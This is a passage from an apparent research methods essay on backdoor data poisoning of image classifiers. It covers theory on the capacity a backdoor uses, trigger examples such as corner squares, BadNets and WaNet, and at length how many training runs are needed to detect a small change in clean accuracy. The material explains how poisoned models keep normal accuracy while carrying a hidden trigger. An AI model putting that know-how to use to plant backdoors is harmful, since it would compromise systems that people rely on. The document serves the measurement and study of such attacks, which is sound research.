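The assumptions fit deep networks only loosely. Wang and colleagues assume that clean inputs become rarer with distance from the class centre in every direction, but photographs of one class probably form several clusters. They also assume that the same trigger is added to every poisoned input, whereas BadNets overwrites pixels and WaNet warps each image differently. The theory can also be applied to a network's internal features, which may fit the assumptions better, but training on poisoned data changes those features too.

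Wang and colleagues also trained networks at a 5% poisoning rate with small corner squares of different brightness. On MNIST, where the corners are black, clean accuracy was 82% with brightness 1 out of 255 and 99% with brightness 30. Lower accuracy with the dimmer square fits the theory, but the 17-point gap is far more than the 5.3 points an ideal learner could lose, so the network evidently had not found the best classifier for its data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 82% to 93% over the same range. That result is harder to interpret because both squares look nearly black in a photograph and the comparison includes no network trained on clean data.

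### Capacity spent on the backdoor

A model might have to give up some ordinary accuracy to learn the backdoor. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) defines a measure of spare capacity, called memorisation capacity. The paper calls a set of inputs irrelevant if ordinary data practically never fall in it. Memorisation capacity is the largest number of separate irrelevant sets that the classifier can label in any combination while still labelling ordinary data correctly.

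Suppose every ordinary input is a point on the floor of a room, and a linear classifier gives a weight to each of the three coordinates. Height is zero on the floor, so an attacker can use it as the trigger and change its weight without affecting predictions on ordinary inputs. More generally, if the data occupy s of d dimensions, the capacity is at least d − s. If the data fill a solid region, a linear classifier can have a capacity of zero.

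Manoj and Blum prove that a backdoor attack can succeed if and only if the classifier can memorise at least one set of triggered inputs in this way. The number of poisoned examples the attacker needs doesn't depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoning rate can be tiny. If the classifier has spare capacity and enough clean data, the expected drop in clean accuracy is close to zero.

The proof assumes two classes, a classifier that makes no errors on ordinary data, and a learner that minimises training error. The third assumption is reasonable because large networks can often fit their whole training set. The second is less reasonable for CIFAR-10, where good models still get about 6% of test images wrong. The theorem makes it unlikely that a big network would lose much clean accuracy because of limited capacity, but it doesn't rule out a loss of a tenth of a percentage point.

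In *Backdoor learning curves*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of classifier capacity. They raised the weight of the poisoned examples in the training objective from 0 to 1 and measured the loss on clean and triggered test inputs. The clean loss of sufficiently flexible classifiers stayed almost constant even with a lot of poison. Strongly regularised classifiers often learned the ordinary task but not the backdoor.

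They also trained two sizes of network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, at two poisoning rates.

| Network and training length | Clean accuracy, 5% poison | Clean accuracy, 15% poison | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 10 epochs | 95.88% | 95.68% | −0.20 |
| ResNet18, 50 epochs | 97.37% | 97.20% | −0.17 |
| ResNet50, 10 epochs | 97.81% | 98.26% | +0.45 |
| ResNet50, 50 epochs | 98.81% | 98.90% | +0.09 |

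The smaller network lost accuracy and the larger one gained, as one might expect if capacity matters. But if the poison replaced clean images, the missing data alone would lower ResNet18's accuracy by about 0.24 and 0.15 points with b = 0.5, which is close to the loss observed. Chance could also easily produce four small differences of mixed sign, and without a 0% row, these differences aren't estimates of Δ.

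### Poison as a regulariser

A speech experiment (see "Deciding whether one measured difference is real") led to the suggestion that poison can improve clean accuracy. A network that fits its training set too closely learns accidental details. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, and random crops make those details harder to learn, and a few odd patterns or false labels might do the same.

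Any regularising benefit from poisoning is probably small at a 1% poisoning rate, because the poison changes only one image in a hundred, while random crops and flips change most images in every epoch. The benefit also depends on how much regularisation the clean model still lacks. If better-tuned weight decay would raise the clean model's accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%, poisoning would be unlikely to raise it by much more than 0.2 points.

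Cinà and colleagues' results are some evidence against the idea. The weights of their linear classifiers grew as the models learned the backdoor, whereas weight decay shrinks weights. Flexible non-linear classifiers could learn the backdoor without this growth, so the finding may not apply to deep networks.

If poison regularises, the gain in clean accuracy should be largest where overfitting is worst, for example in a big network trained on few images without crops or flips. The gain should shrink as ordinary regularisation improves, and high poisoning rates should lower accuracy instead. A researcher can test this by training poisoned and clean models at several strengths of weight decay, with the same number of runs for each. The hypothesis would gain support if the difference disappeared once both kinds of model had well-tuned weight decay, and would lose support if the gain stayed the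 same at every strength. Training more models with only the false labels or only the trigger would then show which part of the poison helps.

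## How much accuracy varies between identical training runs

In 2023 Jordan measured the seed's effect by training ResNet-9, a small convolutional network (one that scans an image with learned filters), on CIFAR-10. Jordan trained it 60,000 times at each of four lengths, changing only the seed. The shortest length was zero epochs, which tests only the random starting weights.

| Epochs | Standard deviation (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
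|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the mean was 94.42%, so about 95% of runs scored between 94.1% and 94.7%. The luckiest passed 95%.

The gap between the best and worst run is a poor measure of noise because it grows with the number of runs. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15 points, the extremes of 60,000 runs should lie about 1.3 points apart, close to what Jordan found. In the earlier paper *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard trained a similar network with 10,000 seeds. The scores ranged from 89.01% to 90.83%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. A bell curve with that standard deviation would also give a gap of about 1.8 points, matching the observed range. Picard concluded that some seeds are intrinsically better than others, but chance alone would produce extremes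 this far apart.

### Lucky seeds do not stay lucky

Jordan tested whether some seeds really produce better networks by splitting the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If they do, a run that scores well on one half should also score well on the other. Scores on the two halves were correlated in short trainings, but the correlation was almost gone after 64 epochs. The quarter of runs that scored best on the first half were on average only 0.02 points above the mean on the second, and the single best network on the first half was no better than average on the second.

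Training 100 networks and keeping the one with the highest test score does not produce a noticeably better classifier.

### A coin flip for every test image

Let e_i be the share of runs that misclassify test image i. For an easy image e_i is close to 0, and for an ambiguous one it might be 0.4. Any single run misclassifies image i with probability e_i. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, the result has variance e_i(1 − e_i).

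A run's test error is the average of n such flips. If the flips are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum of the flips by n divides its variance by n²:

variance of test error = (1/n²) Σ e_i(1 − e_i).

For the 64-epoch runs, this formula gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the measured value was 0.149. Jordan also checked pairs of images. In one pair, 36.2% of the runs classified the first image correctly and 60.7% the second. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Of the nearly 50 million pairs in the test set, only five differ from the prediction by more than 2 percentage points. But after 4 epochs the formula gives 0.22 points and the measured value was 0.56, so independent flips alone can't explain the spread in short runs.

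The formula requires e_i for every image, which takes many runs to estimate. With two classes, a shortcut requires only the error rate. It assumes that the runs are calibrated as a group, meaning that of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", 30% are cats. Jordan cites earlier work showing that this approximately holds.

Suppose a share q of runs answer "cat" for some image. With probability q it is a cat, and a share 1 − q of the runs are wrong. With probability 1 − q it isn't, and a share q are wrong. The expected error on such images is 2q(1 − q), while the variance of each flip is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. Averaged over all images, this gives

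variance of test error ≈ error / (2n).

With 5% error on 10,000 images, the formula gives a variance of 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025, so the standard deviation is about 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested the formula on the 511 two-class tasks made by splitting the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in every possible way, and its predictions closely matched the measured spreads (R² = 0.996).

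Jordan proves that if training is calibrated, the variance in test accuracy between runs is at least error/(kn), where k is the number of classes and n is the number of test examples. If errors are also independent, it follows that the variance is at most error/(2n). For the 64-epoch networks, these limits correspond to standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.17 points. The measured value is 0.15, which is closer to the upper limit, so that limit is a sensible first guess before any training.

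### What the binomial formula measures

The earlier figure of 0.23 points for test-set error at 94.4% accuracy came from the binomial variance formula, error × (1 − error) / n. For 5% error on 10,000 images, that formula gives a standard deviation of 0.22 points, compared with 0.16 from the coin-flip formula. They differ because the binomial formula estimates how one trained model's score varies between test sets, while the coin-flip formula estimates how the score on one fixed test set varies between training runs.

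Suppose every run misclassifies the same 500 images out of 10,000. Retraining never changes the score, so the run-to-run standard deviation is zero. The binomial formula still gives 0.22 points, and rightly, because another test set might contain 480 or 520 such images. In general,

error × (1 − error) = average of e_i(1 − e_i) + variance of e_i across images.

Retraining measures only the first term on the right. For Jordan's 64-epoch networks, the binomial formula overstated the run-to-run variance by a factor of about 2.5. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) also applies the coin-flip model to language models that attempt the same coding problem five times.

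### Similar quality, noisy scores

Subtracting the variance due to the coin flips from the total variance in test scores gives an estimate of how much the networks truly differ in distribution-wise accuracy. For the 64-epoch runs, 0.149² − 0.145² is about 0.001, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.03 points. (Jordan's exact formula also multiplies the difference by n/(n − 1), which barely changes the result here.) Jordan also trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet. Their test scores had a standard deviation of 0.118 points, but their distribution-wise accuracy had one of only about 0.034.

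Every seed gives practically the same quality, so one run is enough for someone who just wants a good model. A researcher measuring Δ needs more than one clean run and one poisoned run, because they can't observe distribution-wise accuracy. They see a score on 10,000 images, and each score has 0.15 points of noise from the flips.

The difference in accuracy between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.15, or 0.21 points. If poisoning really lowers accuracy by 0.2 points, the poisoned model will still score higher in about one pair of runs in six.

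The networks are about equally good, but averaging over runs still helps because it averages out the flips. More test images would have the same effect. With a million images, the flips would add only about 0.015 points of noise to a score, and a single run per arm would measure Δ with a standard deviation of about 0.05 points. Few datasets have a test set that large, so researchers usually have to train more models instead.

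### Noise that more runs cannot remove

With unlimited runs, a researcher would know the exact error rate of every test image under both clean and poisoned training. Let d_i be the error rate of image i under poisoned training minus its error rate under clean training. The clean-accuracy change on the test set is the negative of the average d_i. Another 10,000 images would give a somewhat different average. If the d_i have standard deviation s across n test images, the choice of images gives the average a standard error of s/√n, which training more models does not reduce.

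For example, suppose poisoning doesn't change the error rate on 90% of images, raises it by 20 percentage points on 5.5%, and lowers it by 20 points on 4.5%. Then Δ is −0.2 points and s is about 0.063. With 10,000 images, the standard error is 0.063 points, so even with unlimited training runs the 95% interval would be about −0.32 to −0.08 points.

With r runs per arm and a run-to-run standard deviation of σ, the two kinds of noise combine into a standard error of

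√(2σ²/r + s²/n).

With σ = 0.15 points, one run per arm gives 0.22 points in this example and twenty give 0.08. Beyond that, new test images would help more than new runs. ("How many training runs a comparison needs" deals with the choice of r.)

The test-set term is fairly small because both arms are tested on the same images. An image that is equally hard for both has d_i = 0 and adds nothing to Δ. If poisoning raised every image's error rate by the same amount, s would be zero and the test set would add no error.

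A researcher can estimate s by finding the share of runs in each arm that get each image wrong, then measuring how much the difference between the arms varies across images. With few runs, noise in those shares makes the estimate too large. Jordan's 64-epoch runs had an average flip variance of about 0.021 per image. With five runs per arm, the flips would add about 0.0084 to the variance of the differences, about twice the 0.004 that the poison contributes in the example. The researcher has to subtract the flips' contribution from the variance before estimating s.

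The s/√n term doesn't matter if the question is only how two attacks rank on the standard CIFAR-10 test set, because those 10,000 images are then the whole population.

### One changed bit

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested whether the initial weights, the data order and the augmentation contribute separate shares of the noise. They trained a 14-layer network on CIFAR-10, varying one source at a time and holding the others fixed, with 100 runs for each source. They also included the small rounding differences that arise when a graphics processor runs in its fastest mode.

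| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 |
| Data order | 0.25 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 0.22 |
| All of these | 0.26 |
| One bit of one initial weight | 0.21 |

If the first four sources acted independently, their variances would add up to a standard deviation of about 0.47 points, but together they gave only 0.26. For the last row, Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, which produced almost the full spread. In one such pair of runs, the accuracies were 0.18 points apart after the first epoch and more than 10 points apart after the third. The runs ended training at 90.0% and 90.12%.

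Training amplifies any difference between two networks, however small, until they make different mistakes. Jordan replicated this result by multiplying one weight in a network by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with entirely different seeds. In very short training runs, however, the sources of randomness did contribute separately to the variation.

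In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) found that tiny disturbances reliably make identical training runs diverge during an early "chaotic" phase, and that this effect fades quickly as training continues. Summers and Dinneen had found almost as much spread in final accuracy when they introduced randomness only after 50 of 500 epochs. The results may be compatible, because Kwok and colleagues compared the networks' weights and internal activations, while Summers and Dinneen measured the spread in accuracy.

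Using the same seeds for the clean and poisoned models does no harm, but it probably won't remove much noise from the comparison. The first batch with a poisoned image changes the weights by far more than one bit, and from then on the two runs probably diverge as if their seeds were different. Linear classifiers are an exception, since all of Summers and Dinneen's linear models made identical predictions after single-bit changes.

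### Typical values for other networks

These two studies also give spreads for other datasets and networks, which can be checked against the √(error/(2n)) limit.

| Data and network | Runs | Mean accuracy | Measured standard deviation (points) | √(error/(2n)) (points) | Measured in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 100 | 99.14% | 0.05 | 0.07 | Summers and Dinneen |
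| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 500 | 90.70% | 0.20 | 0.22 | *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-14 | 100 | 90.0% | 0.26 | 0.22 | Summers and Dinneen |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20 | 71.9% | 0.10 | 0.17 | Summers and Dinneen |
| ImageNet, pretrained ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.48% | 0.10 | 0.16 | *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* |
| ImageNet, pretrained vision transformer | 50 | 76.83% | 0.11 | 0.15 | *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* |

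Only ResNet-14 exceeds the limit, perhaps because its runs differ slightly in true quality. The pretrained models all started from the same weights, apart from a new final layer, so training from scratch might give a wider spread. ImageNet scores vary less than CIFAR-10 scores despite ImageNet's higher error rate, partly because the ImageNet test set has 50,000 images.

### Trainings whose runs really differ

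In some settings the seed changes the quality of the network as well as its score, and √(error/(2n)) then understates the noise.

Stopping training early can make identical runs differ more in their real accuracy. After 4 epochs, Jordan's networks had a distribution-wise standard deviation of 0.52 points, so real differences accounted for almost all of the test-set standard deviation of 0.56. But Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, trained a faster-learning network for at most 20 epochs, with 10,000 runs per setting, and found a distribution-wise standard deviation of only 0.018 to 0.037 points and a test-set standard deviation of 0.116 to 0.157. A backdoor experiment with a short schedule is therefore not necessarily noisy, but the researcher has to check that training has converged.

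Augmentation and step size also affect how much accuracy varies between runs. In the 2023 experiments, removing augmentation and removing 80% of the training images each lowered accuracy to about 87.5%, but the variance was 3.5 times larger without augmentation than with fewer images. A researcher who turns off random crops so that they can't cut away the trigger can therefore expect noisier scores. Doubling the best step size raised the test-set standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but Jordan estimates that it made the distribution-wise variance five times larger.

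Fine-tuning a pretrained language model can be far less stable than training the CIFAR-10 networks. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. The standard deviation of the test scores was 0.80 points for BERT-base and 2.24 points for BERT-large. The distribution-wise standard deviation, which reflects real differences between models rather than the particular choice of test examples, was 0.21 points for BERT-base and 2.08 points for BERT-large. Retraining BERT-large and keeping the best run can therefore produce a better model, which is not true of the CIFAR-10 networks.

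Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a related model, RoBERTa-large, with five seeds on each of 13 language tasks. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.07 to 18.22 points, depending on the task. (The paper calls this "variance", but its formula is a standard deviation.) In the task with the widest spread, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and its mean accuracy was 69.6%. Three runs near 84% and two near 47%, about the level of guessing, would produce these figures, so some of the runs may have failed to train. In that case a mean and standard deviation describe the runs badly, and it would be better to report the failed runs separately.

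The last exception is a test set that contains different kinds of images from the training data. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on several other image collections. The distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.071 points on the collection intended to match the original test set, and between 0.179 and 0.257 points on collections of sketches, artistic renditions and objects in unusual settings. In a group of 50 networks, about one pair would differ by more than a point in true accuracy on the sketches.

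### Newer architectures and a noisier metric

The studies with hundreds or thousands of runs date from 2021 to 2024, and most of them used networks that are small by current standards. More recent studies test newer designs but use far fewer seeds.

*Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.38 points for three variants of an image recogniser, each trained with three seeds. Two of the variants differed by 0.1 points on average, with a 95% interval from −0.62 to +0.82. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could be between half and six times the measured value, so the variants with 0.12 and 0.38 may well be equally noisy.

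*Infra-Bench CLS* (2026) fine-tunes large pretrained models on satellite images and scores them by macro F1, which gives each class equal weight. The standard deviation over three seeds ranged from 0.2 points for the least variable model, a vision transformer, to 2.9 for the most variable. In *LUMA* (2026), which tests networks that label every pixel of an image, the average spread was 0.49 points on one dataset and 0.11 on another. The paper treats single-seed scores as sufficient because the differences in its main comparisons are several points, but the same noise would obscure a Δ of 0.2.

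On a hard task, the variation between seeds can depend heavily on the architecture. *PatchAdaNet* (2026) trains models to learn new classes in stages without labels, with 15 seeds per setting. On CIFAR-100, accuracy ranged from 17.9% to 28.5% for the convolutional version and from 29.3% to 32.9% for the transformer version. On CIFAR-10, both stayed within about 2 points.

Accuracy can also vary widely between runs of other large models, as it does with BERT-large. Three fine-tuning runs in *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), a model that answers questions about music videos, scored 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%. The run with the lowest accuracy had the lowest training loss, so the loss could not have been used to identify the weak run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which also fine-tuned a language model, found that variance between training runs was about twice the variance from test sampling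 (see "Changes reported for language models, where few runs are affordable").

Steady accuracy doesn't guarantee that other scores are steady. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST and ten to detect frost in pictures of the Martian surface. They then measured certified robustness, the share of 100 test images for which a program can prove that no pixel changes below a given size will alter the network's answer.

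Across identical training runs on MNIST, the standard deviation was 0.057 points for accuracy but up to 28.9 points for certified robustness. The percentage of heads in 100 independent coin flips has a standard deviation of at most 5 points, so the networks must really differ in robustness. Consistent with this, networks that did well on one half of the test images also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97.

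The frost results are less clear. Certified robustness varied by 4.9 to 6.3 points at five of the six pixel-change limits, not much more than chance could produce, and by 11.8 points at the sixth. The correlation between halves ranged from 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao take this as a sign that a seed that does well on some images may not do well on new ones, but with ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

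A researcher also can't infer the spread of attack success rate from the spread of clean accuracy, so attack success rate needs its own standard deviation, calculated from the same runs.

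## How many training runs a comparison needs

Checklists for reproducible research cover the reporting of seeds and settings, but not how many runs are enough, as *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) points out. Researchers usually work out that number with a power calculation. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) explain the method in *How Many Random Seeds?* for reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error and scores vary widely between seeds. The same calculation works for clean accuracy.

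### Significance level, power and the formula

Let n be the number of runs in each arm and m the number of test images. Let σ be the run-to-run standard deviation of clean accuracy, assumed equal in both arms, and let δ be the size of the smallest change in clean accuracy the researcher wants to detect. The difference between the two arms' mean accuracies has a standard error of σ√(2/n).

The researcher calls the measured change significant if it lies more than z₁ standard errors from zero. The significance level is the probability of a false positive, which is a significant result when the true change is zero. A level of 5% corresponds to z₁ = 1.96. Colas and colleagues got a false positive at this level when they compared two groups of runs of the same program, with five seeds in each group.

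Power is the probability of a significant result when the true change is δ. The estimates then scatter around δ, and 80% of them lie above δ minus 0.84 standard errors. For a power of 80%, this point has to coincide with the significance threshold. With z₂ = 0.84, that means

δ − z₂σ√(2/n) = z₁σ√(2/n),

and solving for n gives

n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/δ².

At 5% significance and 80% power, this is about 15.7σ²/δ².

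| Change to detect (points) | Runs per arm, σ = 0.15 points | Runs per arm, σ = 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 | 44 |
| 0.2 | 9 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 36 | 393 |
| 0.05 | 142 | 1,570 |

Halving the change to detect quadruples the number of runs needed. Only the ratio of δ to σ matters, so the same counts appear in different fields. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, the standard deviation is 5 points, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99 seeds per arm.

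The formula treats σ as known. When the researcher estimates σ from the same runs, small experiments need one or two more runs per arm, so 4 becomes 6 and the other entries rise by one. Reaching 90% power takes about a third more runs than reaching 80%. Colas and colleagues calculate their counts for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in one direction and needs about a fifth fewer runs than a two-sided test. Poisoning could raise or lower clean accuracy, so a two-sided test is the safer choice here.

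For small image classifiers, even the bottom row can be practical. Jordan's fast CIFAR-10 training takes 3.29 seconds per run, so 142 runs in each of the two arms would take about a quarter of an hour in total. But those runs would establish a change of 0.05 points only on the standard test set, since they don't reduce the error from the choice of test images.

The researcher should choose δ for its practical importance. A buyer who tolerates a loss of half a point needs far fewer runs than someone ranking two attacks that differ by 0.1. The difference seen in a small pilot experiment, which Colas and colleagues use in their worked example, is a risky choice for δ because it is noisy. With three runs per arm and σ = 0.15, its standard error is 0.12 points. A true change of 0.1 could easily appear as 0.25, and the formula would then give 6 runs instead of 36.

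Showing that poisoning leaves clean accuracy practically unchanged requires a slightly different run count. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, derive it for equivalence tests, which check whether a difference lies inside a margin δ fixed beforehand. Reaching 80% power takes about 17.1σ²/δ² runs per arm, and they advise never using fewer than five. For σ = 0.15 and δ = 0.2 points, that is 10 runs per arm. The formula assumes that the true change is exactly zero; otherwise, the required count rises steeply. In one of their examples, 12 runs per method are enough if the methods are equal, but about 42 are needed if the true difference is a little over half the margin.

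### What a given number of runs can show

Often the budget allows only a few runs, and the researcher needs to work out how wide the 95% interval around the measured change will be. The table gives the half-width of this interval, using Student's t distribution with 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom.

| Runs per arm | Half-width, σ = 0.15 (points) | Half-width, σ = 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.34 | 1.13 |
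| 5 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

These are typical values, since the interval in a real experiment depends on the standard deviation of its own runs. With three runs per arm, a measured change of zero would still be compatible with a loss of 0.3 points. *A shape-similarity latent space for fluid interfaces* (2026), a fluid-dynamics paper, uses three seeds per model and treats them as evidence against a large effect but not against a small one.

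A comparison can reliably detect only changes larger than the half-width of its confidence interval. If the true change equals the half-width, the interval will exclude zero only about half the time. With ten runs per arm, the half-width is 0.14 points, but the true change has to be about 0.2 points for 80% power.

One training run per arm is not enough to compute a confidence interval. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) used simulations to test the rule of declaring one algorithm better if it wins a single comparison by about two standard deviations. The rule led to false claims about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of the improvements that Bouthillier and colleagues considered meaningful.

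Bouthillier and colleagues call an improvement meaningful if the better algorithm wins at least 75% of single-run comparisons, and they recommend 29 runs to detect one. If scores follow a bell curve, winning 75% of the time corresponds to a difference of 0.95σ, or 0.14 points at σ = 0.15. The formula above gives 18 runs for that difference. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend more mainly because they aim for 95% power.

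### Estimating σ from a pilot

Researchers often run a small pilot to estimate σ, but with three runs the 95% confidence interval for σ extends from about half the estimate to about six times the estimate. The number of runs needed grows with σ², so if a three-run pilot leads to a plan of 9 runs per arm, the number actually needed could be anywhere from 3 to about 350.

A pilot of five runs is still risky. Colas and colleagues consider a case that needs 17 runs per arm. If the pilot underestimates σ by 40%, which is not unusual with five runs, the researcher will plan only 7 runs per arm and have roughly an even chance of detecting the difference. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculation gives.

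Knopov and Shvai tested the whole procedure on 1,000 small CIFAR-10 networks that differed only in their seed. They repeatedly drew a pilot of five runs per arm, calculated how many runs an equivalence test would need for 80% power, and drew that many new runs. The test succeeded in only 60% to 66% of the trials, partly because a few seeds produced much worse networks than the rest, and 60% of the pilots contained none of the worst 5%.

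They correct for this by replacing the pilot's variance with the upper end of its one-sided 80% confidence interval. This raised the success rate to between 78% and 80%, but required about one and a half times the sample size. The correction multiplies the calculated number of runs by 1.74 for a pilot with five runs per arm, and by 2.4 for one with three.

A researcher who can't afford a large pilot has other ways to improve the estimate.

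**Pooling the arms** narrows the interval for σ. For arms of equal size, the pooled variance is the average of the arms' variances, each calculated around that arm's own mean. With three clean and three poisoned runs, the interval is 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With five arms of three runs each, it is 0.7 to 1.8 times. Pooling works only if the arms have similar spreads, so an attack that occasionally makes training fail should be left out.

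For a converged classifier, √(error/(2m)) estimates the standard deviation between runs without a pilot, where m is the number of test examples. At 94.4% accuracy on 10,000 images, it gives 0.17 points, and detecting a change of 0.2 points then takes 11 runs per arm instead of 9. The binomial variance does not belong in this calculation. Knopov and Shvai found that, when classifying film reviews as positive or negative, adding it to the run-to-run variance would raise the count from 5 runs to 20.

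**A published standard deviation can be used**, but it should come from the same dataset, a similar network and the same length of training. For CIFAR-10, Jordan's standard deviation of 0.15 points means that detecting a change of 0.2 points takes 9 runs per arm. *Torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need* reports 0.23 points for the same dataset, which raises the number to 21. Jordan's networks after only four epochs would need 124. The standard deviation also depends on the task. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 BERT models fine-tuned on three language tasks in the same way, and the standard deviations were 0.2, 0.5 and 6.1 points. The value must also be for accuracy, since other scores, such as Le and Cao's certified robustness, can vary far more.

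### Giving both arms the same seed

Many researchers train the clean and poisoned models with the same list of seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If the accuracies in a pair have correlation ρ, the variance of the average difference is

2σ²(1 − ρ)/n.

When the correlation between paired runs is ρ = 0.9, pairing gives the same precision as ten times as many unpaired runs. When ρ = 0, pairing doesn't improve precision, and when ρ is negative, it makes the estimate less precise.

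Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing whenever in doubt, but they overstate its benefit by giving the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as σ_A + σ_B. The correct value is √(σ_A² + σ_B²), which is 0.21 points rather than 0.30 for two arms with σ = 0.15. Pairing could also help more in their experiments because they drew new training and test sets for each run. An easy test set raises both algorithms' scores, and pairing cancels that shared variation, which is absent from a backdoor experiment with a fixed test set.

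Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99 for runs that shared a seed in a simulated economy of 100 households. The seed seems to determine which of a few tax regimes the simulated government settles on, and adding a basic income rarely changes the regime. In image classifiers, even a one-bit change makes runs diverge, so poisoning the data probably removes most of this correlation.

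Direct evidence that matching seeds helps is mixed. Across several comparisons with matched seeds, Knopov and Shvai found correlations from −0.51 to +0.80, though some rest on only five pairs of runs. For two pairs of CIFAR-10 training methods, the correlations were −0.23 and −0.44, neither distinguishable from zero with ten pairs of runs. If these two negative correlations are real, a matched experiment would need more runs than an unmatched one.

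Using the same seeds in both arms does no harm, but a paired analysis of a few runs can widen the interval because it has only n − 1 degrees of freedom instead of 2(n − 1). *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) compares training methods over three shared seeds, so its intervals extend 4.30 standard errors either side of the mean, whereas an unpaired analysis of three runs per arm would use 2.78. With uncorrelated runs and σ = 0.15, pairing would widen the half-width from 0.34 to 0.53 points. The paired interval is typically narrower only if the correlation ρ between paired runs exceeds about 0.58 with three pairs, 0.31 with five or 0.14 with ten.

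A researcher can check whether paired runs are correlated by comparing the variance of the within-pair differences with the sum of the two arms' variances. If they are about equal, pairing isn't helping. This check needs many runs, because a measured correlation of zero over ten pairs is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.63 to +0.63.

Comparing individual predictions is a more sensitive check. The researcher counts how often a clean and a poisoned model disagree on test images, first for pairs with the same seed and then for pairs with different seeds. If the two rates match, the shared seed probably has no lasting effect. Knopov and Shvai report a similar comparison for two training methods, using scores for individual images. The correlation between the two methods' scores was 0.878 with the same seed and 0.876 with different seeds.

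If the correlation is substantial, the number of pairs needed is (z₁ + z₂)²s²/δ², where s is the standard deviation of the within-pair differences. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests estimating s from a pilot of about ten seeds. The researcher has to choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before the main experiment, because trying both and reporting the better one raises the false positive rate.

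Pairing runs on something other than the seed may work better. A study can poison the same images with each of two triggers, so that if some choices of images do more damage than others, that effect will cancel out of the comparison. Similarly, a study that fine-tunes several pretrained models can start both a clean and a poisoned run from each one.

### Spending a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher poisons one random set of images and trains ten models on it. The runs share any good or bad luck in that choice, and more runs can't average it out. Bouthillier and colleagues give the general formula. If k runs have variance v and an average correlation ρ because they share some fixed choice, their mean has variance

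v/k + ρv(k − 1)/k.

The second term does not go away as k grows.

For example, suppose accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 points from the choice of poisoned images and 0.15 points from the seed. Ten runs on one poisoned set would estimate the attack's mean accuracy with a standard error of 0.11 points. If each run used a new set, the standard error would be 0.06. Accuracy would also vary less between runs on a single set, so the researcher would report a narrower interval even though the estimate was less accurate. Choosing new images for every seed avoids this without any extra training. With ten classes and ten runs, each class can also be the target once.

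In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, runs that varied only the initial weights never estimated performance more precisely than about two fully independent repetitions would, however many runs they used. Runs that varied everything except hyperparameter tuning were as precise as between 2 and 100 independent repetitions, depending on the task. For 100 repetitions, tuning once instead of every time cut the computing time from 1,070 hours to 21. *We need to talk about random seeds* (2022) also calls it risky to compare models using scores that differ only in their seed.

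When several attacks share one clean baseline, the baseline deserves extra runs because its error enters every comparison. With k attacks, n runs per attack and n₀ clean runs, each estimated change has variance σ²(1/n₀ + 1/n). For a fixed total of n₀ + kn runs, this is smallest when

n₀ = n√k.

With nine attacks and 120 runs, an equal split gives the baseline and each attack 12 runs. At σ = 0.15, the estimated difference between each attack and the baseline then has a standard error of 0.061 points. The square-root rule gives the baseline 30 runs and each attack 10, which lowers the standard error to 0.055. An error in the baseline mean shifts all nine estimates in the same direction, but the rule reduces the correlation between any two of them from 0.5 to 0.25.

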